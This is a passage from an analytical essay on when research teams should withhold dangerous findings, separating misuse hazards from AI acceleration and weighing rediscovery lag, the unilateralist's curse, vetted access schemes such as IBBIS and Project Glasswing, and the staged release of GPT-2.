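The minimum comes from comparing what happens if the team publishes with what happens if it doesn't. Suppose a defence arrives in ten years whatever the team does. If the team publishes, attackers can use the finding for all ten years, which leads to 100 expected deaths. If it doesn't, they can use it for only the last six, which leads to 60, so withholding prevents 40. If the defence arrives in three years instead, publishing leads to 30 expected deaths and withholding prevents all of them.

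This assumes that defenders are already working on the problem. Suppose instead that they start only when they hear of the finding, and then need six years. Publishing today leads to 60 expected deaths. Complete silence also leads to 60, because the defenders start in year four and finish in year ten, so the deaths are only postponed. If the team privately warns the defenders today, they finish in year six, attackers have only two years to use the finding, and expected deaths fall to 20. Saving those 40 lives therefore requires both warning the defenders and withholding the finding from everyone else. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest asking whether a few central organisations could put a defence in place if warned in advance.

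A defence also has to reach the people it protects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In a case like this, *T*_d runs until users have installed the fix, and publishing the fix before they can install it can help attackers.

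Estimating *T*ᵣ means asking how attackers might learn of a finding if it is withheld. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession" and list three routes: attackers may discover the finding themselves, hear of it from other attackers, or read it in another group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to decide as if for the whole field, which means leaving out the third route.

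The number of deaths that withholding prevents can depend heavily on whether other teams also withhold. Suppose a published finding would lead to 10 expected deaths a year until a defence is ready in ten years. Another research group would publish it in four years, and attackers would need twelve to discover it on their own. One team's silence then prevents 40 expected deaths, while silence by every team that makes the discovery prevents 100. The first figure applies to a team that can't influence the others. The second is the value of a shared norm if every team followed it, which is a strong assumption.

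Attackers also differ in ability. A state laboratory might make the discovery within a year, while a small group might never make it. If the state accounts for half of the added danger, withholding prevents 5 expected deaths from the state and 20 from everyone else, or 25 in all. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, since states may be the hardest to affect. Rediscovery by attackers hardly matters for an idea that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have.

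### When a milestone doesn't move

The training trick was worth about two weeks of progress. Suppose that with the trick in general use, a certain level of AI would arrive in three years, and that another company would discover and publish the trick a year from now. Developers would have the trick for all three years if the first team publishes it today, and for the last two if the team withholds it. But the trick raises effective compute by 11% no matter when developers start using it, so after three years they would have the same computing power and methods in both cases, and would reach that level of AI on the same day.

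Call the milestone's date with early publication *t*₁ and the trick's full value Δ*t* (here, 14 days). The delay from withholding is then

$$\text{delay} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T_r \le t_1 \\ T_r - t_1 & \text{if } t_1 < T_r < t_1 + \Delta t \\ \Delta t & \text{if } T_r \ge t_1 + \Delta t. \end{cases}$$

If *t*₁ is 100 days away, rediscovery causes no delay if it happens after 90 days, a delay of five days if after 105, and the full 14 days if after 200.

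A short lead time before others rediscover a finding weakens the case for withholding the training trick much more than the case for withholding the attack. If publishing the attack leads to a death in the second year, that death is permanent, even if another group would have published the attack in the fourth. If publishing the trick puts AI two weeks ahead, that lead disappears once everyone would have had the trick anyway. Publication brings forward only the levels of AI reached before then, so it matters most when a dangerous level is close.

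The zero in the formula is correct if progress doesn't speed up later progress, which is only roughly true. Better models bring in revenue sooner, which attracts investment and pays for more chips. They may also help with research, and other people can start building on the published finding.

A small change to the calculation allows for this. Suppose the pace of progress depends on how advanced AI already is. If the team publishes, the field moves two weeks ahead and stays there. If it doesn't, the field gets the same multiplier at rediscovery, but by then it is moving faster, so the multiplier saves less time. The shift that remains is

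$$\Delta t_{\text{lasting}} = \Delta t\left(1 - \frac{v_0}{v_1}\right),$$

where *v*₀ is the pace today and *v*₁ is the pace at rediscovery. If the field is moving 10% faster by then, publishing the training trick moves every later milestone by 1.3 days. If the pace has doubled, it moves them by a week.

A 10% rise in pace leaves a lasting shift of nearly two months for a finding worth 1.6 years of progress, as the transformer may have been in 2017. These figures are upper limits, since some of the rise will come from causes the finding can't influence, such as chip factories already under construction. But compounding becomes important once AI does much of the research, and Amodei thinks this has begun.

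### How soon others catch up

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is the clearest recent example of lead time. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and credited it to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This training taught o1 to write out a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI didn't publish the training recipe, and it hid the chain of thought from users. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, says OpenAI gave two reasons for hiding it, one about safety rules and the other about competitive advantage. He takes the second to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train their models on o1's reasoning.

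About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set out a method that anyone could read. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program rewarded an answer for being correct and for following the required format, and then the training procedure compared each reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

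If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and only correctness counts, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through this training, without worked solutions to copy. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

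Whether four months is the right figure depends on what counts as catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared open and closed models on a selection of tests. It found that R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and that DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, about 8.5 months after o1-preview. Publishing a working method therefore took about half as long as matching the performance. The shorter figure is more useful for estimating how long a finding stays exclusive.

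Even the shorter figure, four months, measures only how long OpenAI kept the recipe to itself after revealing that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, not how long independent discovery would have taken. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that news of a breakthrough can by itself make rivals put more effort into reproducing it, so rediscovery might have taken longer if OpenAI had told nobody about o1. Other companies were also heading in the same direction. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more computing power while a model answers, and DeepSeek had already developed its training algorithm.

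Epoch AI gives one other case, in which a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Findings also spread through gossip and researchers who change jobs.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an older example of several people making a discovery at once. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. Such examples can't show how often rediscovery happens quickly, because people notice the findings that two teams made at almost the same time but can't list the secret findings that no one else has made.

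### What the lag between models measures

Researchers have much better data on how far one group of models trails another. Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher.

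In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. On the hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though the institute considers this comparison weaker because it used fewer tests.

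| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, hacking, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
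| Open and closed models, hacking, 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Open models catching up with the first agents that worked reliably (Cloutier and colleagues) | 4.8 to 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. But the trend rests on three points, and a fall from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6 isn't quite a halving. The other rows give conflicting evidence on whether the lag is shrinking. Still, most of the lags are well under a year, about as long as Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers.

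The four-month lag between models is only a proxy for the lead time of a finding, and it can overstate or understate that lead time. If *T*ᵣ in the formulas were four months, the 40 expected deaths would become about 3.3, and the training trick would move no milestone by more than four months, apart from compounding.

A rival can match a model without making the discovery behind it. The main way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI reports that a version of the smaller model Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, and that about 4 billion tokens of text can be enough for such training. The developers of the smaller model didn't need to know how to produce such reasoning from scratch. A rival may also use a different method, better data or more chips. In all these cases, the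 rival catches up while the original discovery is still secret.

Other rivals know the method but can't yet match the model, so they lag for longer than the method stays secret. Epoch AI points out that a company that learned a competitor's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and many have far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

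Release dates also don't show how early the leading company learned something. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, so the company had been using whatever it learned for at least seven months before the release. Competitors also spend time testing before they release, so one can't simply add seven months to the lag measured from release dates.

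Benchmarks can make the gap between models look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public tests. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any score with a ceiling, models with a fixed training budget eventually catch up with models whose budgets grow exponentially, provided that both benefit from the same advances in methods and hardware. But similar scores can hide a large difference in error rates. If one model gets 99% of answers right and another gets 99.9%, their scores are less than a point apart, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes.

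In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Published lags usually measure the first, but a team deciding whether to withhold a new finding needs the second, which is hard to forecast. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the capabilities he meant, so the release doesn't prove him wrong, but it is a reason to distrust estimates of a comfortable lead.

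For some kinds of misuse, though, the lag between closed and open models is close to the measure we need. A criminal who uses AI to break into networks needs a capable model and doesn't care how its developer trained it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Its estimate doesn't show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026, so the next preparation period could be longer or shorter.

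### Secrets that the owner uses

A team that keeps the fraud method secret prevents its use, unless someone steals it or an insider uses it. But a company will probably use the training trick in its next model even if it keeps the trick secret, so the effect of withholding on the frontier depends on who made the discovery. The table shows how much earlier the next milestone arrives if the trick saves 14 days and nobody else finds it first.

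| Who finds the trick | Publishes it | Uses it in secret | Neither uses nor shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company | 14 days | 14 days | 0 |
| A company three months behind | 14 days | 0 | 0 |
| A university group that can't train large models | 14 days | Not possible | 0 |

As before, if the leader uses the trick in secret, the secrecy slows only its rivals. If the second-place company does so, its gap to the leader shrinks from about 90 days to 76, but the frontier doesn't move unless the leader responds. The university group is the only one of the three whose ordinary secrecy keeps the trick out of every large training run.

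Secrets that speed up research itself could matter more than a training trick. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer to the narrower question of what AI companies would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend.

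Those who expected secrecy mostly gave commercial reasons. Protecting a competitive advantage came up in twelve of the interviews, scarce computing power in ten, and security or the spread of dangerous capabilities in only six. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research work worth $1 million in salaries, so a company could earn more by using the model than by renting it out. Companies' need for revenue and investors, which pushes against secrecy, also came up in ten interviews. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of the 25 interviewees through personal connections, so the counts don't represent the field as a whole. The interviews were about models, but the same commercial reasons apply to withholding a method.

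In-house use also adds to compounding. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies can run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it thought the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years. A company that withholds a method for automating research could therefore widen its lead while outsiders know less about how fast it is progressing. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed worried about this combination and the power it would give whoever was ahead.

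### One disclosure and many contributions

Suppose five research groups discover the fraud method independently. Four keep quiet and the fifth publishes. The four groups' silence keeps the method from the thieves only until that paper appears. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

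Their model assumes that nobody is selfish. Each of *N* groups wants to publish only if doing so is good overall. The true value of publishing is *V*\*, and each group's estimate of it contains a random error. If *V*\* is negative, the chance that at least one group mistakenly thinks it positive is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N,$$

where *F* gives the probability that a group's error falls below a given value. Suppose that the true value is −1 and that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One group alone publishes by mistake 16% of the time. With four groups the chance of publication is about 50%, with five it is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. The model assumes that the groups err independently. If they have all read the same arguments they will tend to make the same mistakes, and each additional group then adds less risk.

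Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinising policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether they were wrong. In AI, two master's students replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

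A group that knows about the curse can correct for it by being more cautious than it would be if it relied on its own estimate alone. If the model assumes that publishing is as likely to be good as bad, two groups do best when each publishes only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and four groups do best with a threshold of 1. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people act alone less often, by enough to cancel the bias. Groups could do this by discussing the question, following an existing institution or holding a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety guidelines.

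The groups can't easily discuss a finding that is dangerous to share, and they may not know about each other. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that each group could imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and publish only if it expects a majority in favour. This requires no communication, though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

One objection to conformity is that progress often depends on people who defy the majority. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that a fairer vote might include the public. They also accept that more conformity would make things worse where people are already too deferential. The curse can also work in reverse.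 If any co-author or reviewer can veto a paper, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group will withhold too much.

The curse applies to any single training trick that several teams know, so the difference between misuse and acceleration appears only when we look at many findings together. Ten equally good fraud methods are substitutes for a thief, who needs one that works. If nine teams keep quiet and the tenth publishes, the thief loses very little. An AI company can use all ten training tricks in the same model, and their effects on the arrival date add up:

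$$\Delta t_{\text{total}} = \frac{\ln m_1 + \ln m_2 + \dots + \ln m_n}{\ln g}.$$

Ten tricks worth 14 days each bring a milestone forward by about 140 days. If five teams withhold theirs and nobody rediscovers them in time, the figure falls to 70 days, even though the other five teams publish. In practice tricks overlap, so withholding five would probably delay the milestone by less than 70 days. Some kinds of misuse also differ from the fraud. If an attack requires several separate pieces of knowledge, withholding one can still prevent it, even after someone has published the rest.

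Suppose, as before, that computing power grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold. If a whole field responsible for a tenth of the improvement in methods neither published nor used its findings, overall progress would slow by about 4%, and a milestone three years away would arrive roughly 46 days later. This overestimates the delay, because other teams would rediscover some of the findings within those three years. Rivals may also respond, and in Gan's race one company's near-halt had only about a quarter of the effect of a common rule.

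Most of the delay that withholding could have caused lay in two findings, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. They made up 88% of the logarithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, so permanently withholding every other innovation in their study would have removed at most 12% of it. For each of the two, a single team's paper was enough to give the method to everyone.

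## Who can safely be told?

A team that withholds a finding from the public can still share it with some people. The team with the fraud method could send it to security staff at banks and phone companies, who need it to build detection systems. Many more people can help protect pensioners than want to rob them, and the two groups differ in ways the team can check, such as where they work and why they want the method.

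Suppose 1,000 people ask for the details of a method, and 980 are defenders and 20 are thieves. If a check of identity and purpose admits 95% of the defenders and 10% of the thieves, 931 defenders and two thieves receive the method. Publication would have given it to all 20 thieves, and to others who would never have risked applying. Vetting therefore reduces the danger while excluding only 5% of the defenders, but it doesn't remove the danger, because the two thieves who get through could still pass the method on.

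### Checking people instead of content

Checking people is most useful when nobody can tell from the material itself whether it is dangerous. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) recommend checking the users of AI protein-design tools, because current software can't reliably predict whether a new protein would be harmful. They borrow the idea from rules against money laundering, which require banks to verify customers' identity, refuse sanctioned people and watch for suspicious transactions.

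Under their proposal, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms their identity and purpose. The organisation that runs the tool, called the host, decides which institutions to trust, refuses anyone on government exclusion lists and monitors what users do. A vaccine researcher who generates sequences resembling influenza proteins would pass a review, but someone who generated the same sequences after claiming to study mitochondrial genomes would face harder questions. An institution that keeps vouching for problem users could lose access for all its staff, and hosts could share lists of the people they have excluded.

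The main penalty is loss of access, which works because the tool stays on the host's computers. A team that shares a finding can't take it back, so the team has to rely on the first check and on any agreement the recipient has signed.

### A scheme for a paper and two for models

One working scheme of this kind accompanies *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In a study done on computers, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI tools could redesign proteins such as the poison ricin so that the screening missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they then spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and others to find and fix the weaknesses, and postponed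 publication until the fixes were in wide use.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to the sensitive data and code, which are grouped into tiers by hazard. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The scheme allows material to be declassified once the risk falls, and transferred to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft, which helped design the scheme, believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

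The scheme fits the advice in *Information hazards in biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2019) to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. A small group of DNA companies most needed the details, and they could install a fix before anyone else heard of the problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI have used vetting on a larger scale, though for models rather than findings. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Willison (2026) quotes the company's reason: such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic shared the model for defensive work with 11 partner companies and organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

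In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more recipients in over 15 countries, who first had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the original partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers a later model to cyber defenders and life scientists who pass its verification programmes. By default, the company keeps their data for 30 days to monitor safety.

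OpenAI restricted one kind of use instead of a whole model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra with safeguards and, at first, to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in an existing trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

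OpenAI runs a programme for defenders called Daybreak, with a basic tier (Blue) and a stricter one (Red). Under OpenAI's later rules, only organisations approved for Red can use Astra with fewer refusals of security requests, and individuals can't apply for that tier. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell or pass on their access. OpenAI also verifies identities, monitors use and requires individual users to have hardware security keys, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

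These checks matter because approved users can get far more help. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can get, completed 95% of a set of advanced security requests, while the general model it was built from completed 1.5%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into refusals from the leading models. Vetting therefore hinders defenders who haven't yet passed it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and by June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

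### The training trick passes every check

Suppose the team with the training trick copies the *Science* scheme. An engineer at a leading AI company applies under her own name. Her employer has excellent security, and she honestly states that she wants to train better models for less money. None of the other applicants means harm either, so screening for bad intent excludes nobody.

Choosing the best-qualified applicants makes matters worse, because they would speed AI up most. The launch partners of Project Glasswing, which include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, were sensible choices for fixing software that much of the world depends on. But they would be close to the worst people to tell about the training trick, since they develop advanced models or supply the chips and data centres for them.

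The number of recipients also matters less for acceleration than for misuse. Keeping the fraud method from 18 of 20 thieves prevents most of the thefts. But the leading AI company can bring the next milestone forward by the full 14 days on its own, so sharing the training trick with only the five largest developers would bring it forward as much as publishing the trick would.

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, point out that developers can release a model's code and training data and still limit who can use it, if training takes more computing power than most people can afford. This is a useful barrier against a lone attacker but not against acceleration, because the companies whose use of a finding matters for acceleration can afford the computing power.

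The recipients' employers have opposite interests in the two cases. A bank that learns of the fraud method wants to stop it. An AI company that learns of the training trick saves $10 million on a $100 million training run, and an engineer who kept the trick to herself would cost her employer that much.

### A promise not to use it

A team could instead ask recipients to promise not to use the finding to advance AI. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports a similar arrangement for interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. People from different organisations would form a network, commit not to use their understanding to push the capabilities frontier, and share findings freely with one another.

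Soares guessed that interpretability wasn't yet close to findings that would greatly improve AI, and he thought closing the field would hinder its growth. But he expected the field to reach such findings before it had done enough to make AI safe, so the work would eventually have to become private. He thought it was much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

A promise addresses use, which is the right problem, but Soares doesn't say how the network would enforce it. One commenter on his post proposed non-disclosure agreements (legally binding or based on honour), central lists of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet.

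The risk of a leak grows with the size of the network. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking a finding, independently of the others. The chance that *n* members keep it secret for *T* years is then

$$P = 0.99^{\,nT}.$$

| Members | Four months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 85% | 61% | 22% |
| 200 | 51% | 13% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's recipe for reasoning models stayed exclusive for about four months. A network of 50 could probably keep a secret for that long, but it would probably leak the findings most worth withholding, which nobody else would reach for years.

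A leak of the fraud method does harm once it reaches a thief, and most bank staff will never meet one. A leak of the training trick only has to reach an engineer at a leading AI company to do harm, and members of the network might well have friends or former colleagues there.

Members may also go to work for such a company. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired someone away from Apple with a pay package of over $200 million. A member who moved would have to watch her new colleagues spend $100 million on a training run she knew how to do for $90 million. If she told them how, the rest of the network would have trouble proving it. Fraud leaves victims and bank records, but the only outward sign of the training trick would be a somewhat better or cheaper model, and the company could say its own engineers had found the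 trick. The network could expel her, but she would keep everything she had learned.

Other commenters on Soares's post objected to secrecy itself. One compared interpretability tools to popular software, which improves because thousands of people use it and report its faults. They would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. That is a good argument for sharing tools that make AI safer, but not for sharing a training trick that only makes AI cheaper to train. Another commenter feared that if cautious researchers held back, the fastest systems would come from teams who believe that more capable AI will automatically have the right aims. This concern applies to the training trick too, because a cautious team that refuses to use it may fall behind a careless one that finds it independently.

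### Contracts that limit use

A non-disclosure agreement limits who learns a finding, but a contract can also limit what those people do with it. Under the terms of OpenAI's trusted-access programme for biology, customers may do only the research described in their approved application, and false information in it is a material breach. OpenAI has some chance of catching violations because customers use the model through its systems.

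A contract for the training trick might let recipients reproduce it on small models and measure its effect, but forbid them to use it in any large training run. To detect a violation, someone would have to inspect every signatory's training code, which companies guard as a trade secret. An honest company whose engineers later found the trick independently would also have difficulty proving that they had, so its lawyers might well advise it not to look at the trick.

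If all the leading companies signed the same agreement, none would fall behind by keeping it. But Felstead warns that fear of antitrust law may deter AI companies even from cooperation that clearly makes AI safer. The potential problems include exchanging commercially sensitive information and agreeing to restrict output, and a deal to share the training trick but not use it could raise both. Felstead suggests new legislation or guidance from regulators to make safety cooperation legally secure.

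Companies can share misuse findings more easily than acceleration findings. A company that hears of a new way round its safeguards wants to block it, and usually loses nothing if its rivals do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders can't judge how well it handles even misuse findings.

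### People without the means to use it

The team with the training trick could also tell only people who can't train large models. A university group without much computing power can't advance the most capable models by itself. But the trick could still reach AI companies, because the group's students may take jobs there and its researchers build their careers on publishing.

Outside evaluators, who test companies' models for dangerous abilities, could make better use of the information, and often they need to know only how large the effect is. Someone planning safety tests for next year's models can work with the news that training has become a tenth cheaper, whereas a bank can't build a detector knowing only that a new kind of fraud exists. The team could therefore tell evaluators the size of the effect and withhold the method, so that an evaluator who later joined an AI company would have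 little to reveal. This would be riskier for a finding as large as the transformer, since the number alone might prompt every company to search for the method.

Governments can make leaking a crime, which a private network can't do, and they can use a warning to prepare new rules. But officials who want their country to win an AI race have a reason to pass the trick to their own companies. A research team can also hardly punish a government for breaking a promise. Here, too, officials may need to know only the size of the effect.

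### Who chooses the circle

All these arrangements let someone decide who learns what, which adds to the fear that secrecy concentrates control over AI. Felstead cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, on the most extreme version, in which a small group uses AI to seize power.

The restrictions on models give some grounds for concern. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's safety framework governs a model's capabilities, not who can use it. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company profits from accepting the customers it vets. OpenAI does say that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval.

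A government can also override the company's choices. The United States issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access for some American organisations, with the government's approval. A hospital or power company abroad that relied on such a model for its security could lose access because of a US government decision.

Supporters of vetting reply that good rules can limit this power. Carter and Butchello make fair access one of their two central principles and want transparent, consistent criteria. They also argue that hosting a tool online can let more people use it safely than giving out copies would. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers, so that people without a university post aren't shut out. In the *Science* scheme, an outside organisation controls access, and the material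 can become public when the danger has passed.

These replies are fairly convincing for misuse, because telling more honest defenders improves security and informs only a few more attackers. For acceleration, telling more AI companies spreads power more evenly but also helps more of them develop AI faster.

Publication also spreads power unevenly, since the largest developers seem to gain most from it. If the members of a closed circle keep a promise not to use the training trick, they gain only some advance notice of what others may soon be able to do. A circle whose members share findings privately and do use them is more dangerous, because they would pull ahead of everyone outside. An independent organisation like IBBIS could decide who joins, but it would still have to inspect the members' training runs to check that they were keeping their promise.

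## Have public debates kept the two reasons apart?

A promise not to use a finding makes sense for the training trick, but it would defeat the purpose of telling banks about the fraud method. A team that withholds a finding therefore needs to know which danger it wants to prevent, and outsiders need to know this to judge the decision. AI companies have seldom made it clear. The best-known cases can be compared by the reason the company gave, the danger its restraint could reduce, and who gained.

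### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

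OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine-month delay gave researchers time to work against misuse and the public time to become warier of what it read. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One of them examined how extremists might use GPT-2, and another examined how reliably software could detect its text.

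All this fits a misuse hazard well, although the defenders made little progress in the time they had. In August, OpenAI reported that automatic detectors had reached accuracy in the low to mid-90s percent, and that a usable detector would probably need 99.9% or more. If a website receives a million posts a day and 1% are fake, a detector that is right 95% of the time catches 9,500 fakes but also flags 49,500 genuine posts. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time flags only 990 genuine posts.

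OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway, partly because it had found little misuse. It had monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to understand little of the technology, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think media attention after the announcement prompted these discussions. They also concede that their monitoring couldn't rule out attempts by governments or sophisticated criminals to misuse the model.

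The staged release did much less to prevent acceleration. In its announcement, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and predicted that more computing power and data would improve it further. An engineer at another company could see from this what to try next. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia's researchers had trained a version more than five times as large.

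OpenAI wasn't trying to prevent acceleration. It wrote that nobody could control research of this kind "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", apparently as a reason against such control. Someone worried about acceleration could see that slowdown as a reason for control.

The groups that could train a copy of the model were mostly not the people OpenAI feared. This weakens the argument, which MIT Technology Review attributed to some researchers, that the replications had made the withholding moot. Solaiman and colleagues divide potential attackers into people with little skill or money, programmers who could build, say, a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state agencies. A state agency might have reproduced the model from the paper, but a spammer needed somebody to publish a working copy. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI knew of no full-size copy that had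 been released publicly.

Two student replications of GPT-2 show the difference. Connor Leahy, in Munich, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible, so only their model could have helped a spammer.

The objection would have been strong, though, if the concern had been acceleration. The groups that can reproduce a large model within months are the same ones whose progress matters for acceleration, so their success would show that withholding the method had gained very little time. Critics treated replication as settling the matter, and so applied a good argument about acceleration to a policy that was about misuse.

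The objection had merit by the end of the delay. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. The last stage of the delay can't have prevented much misuse, but it served OpenAI's aim of starting a debate about publication.

### What researchers thought in 2019

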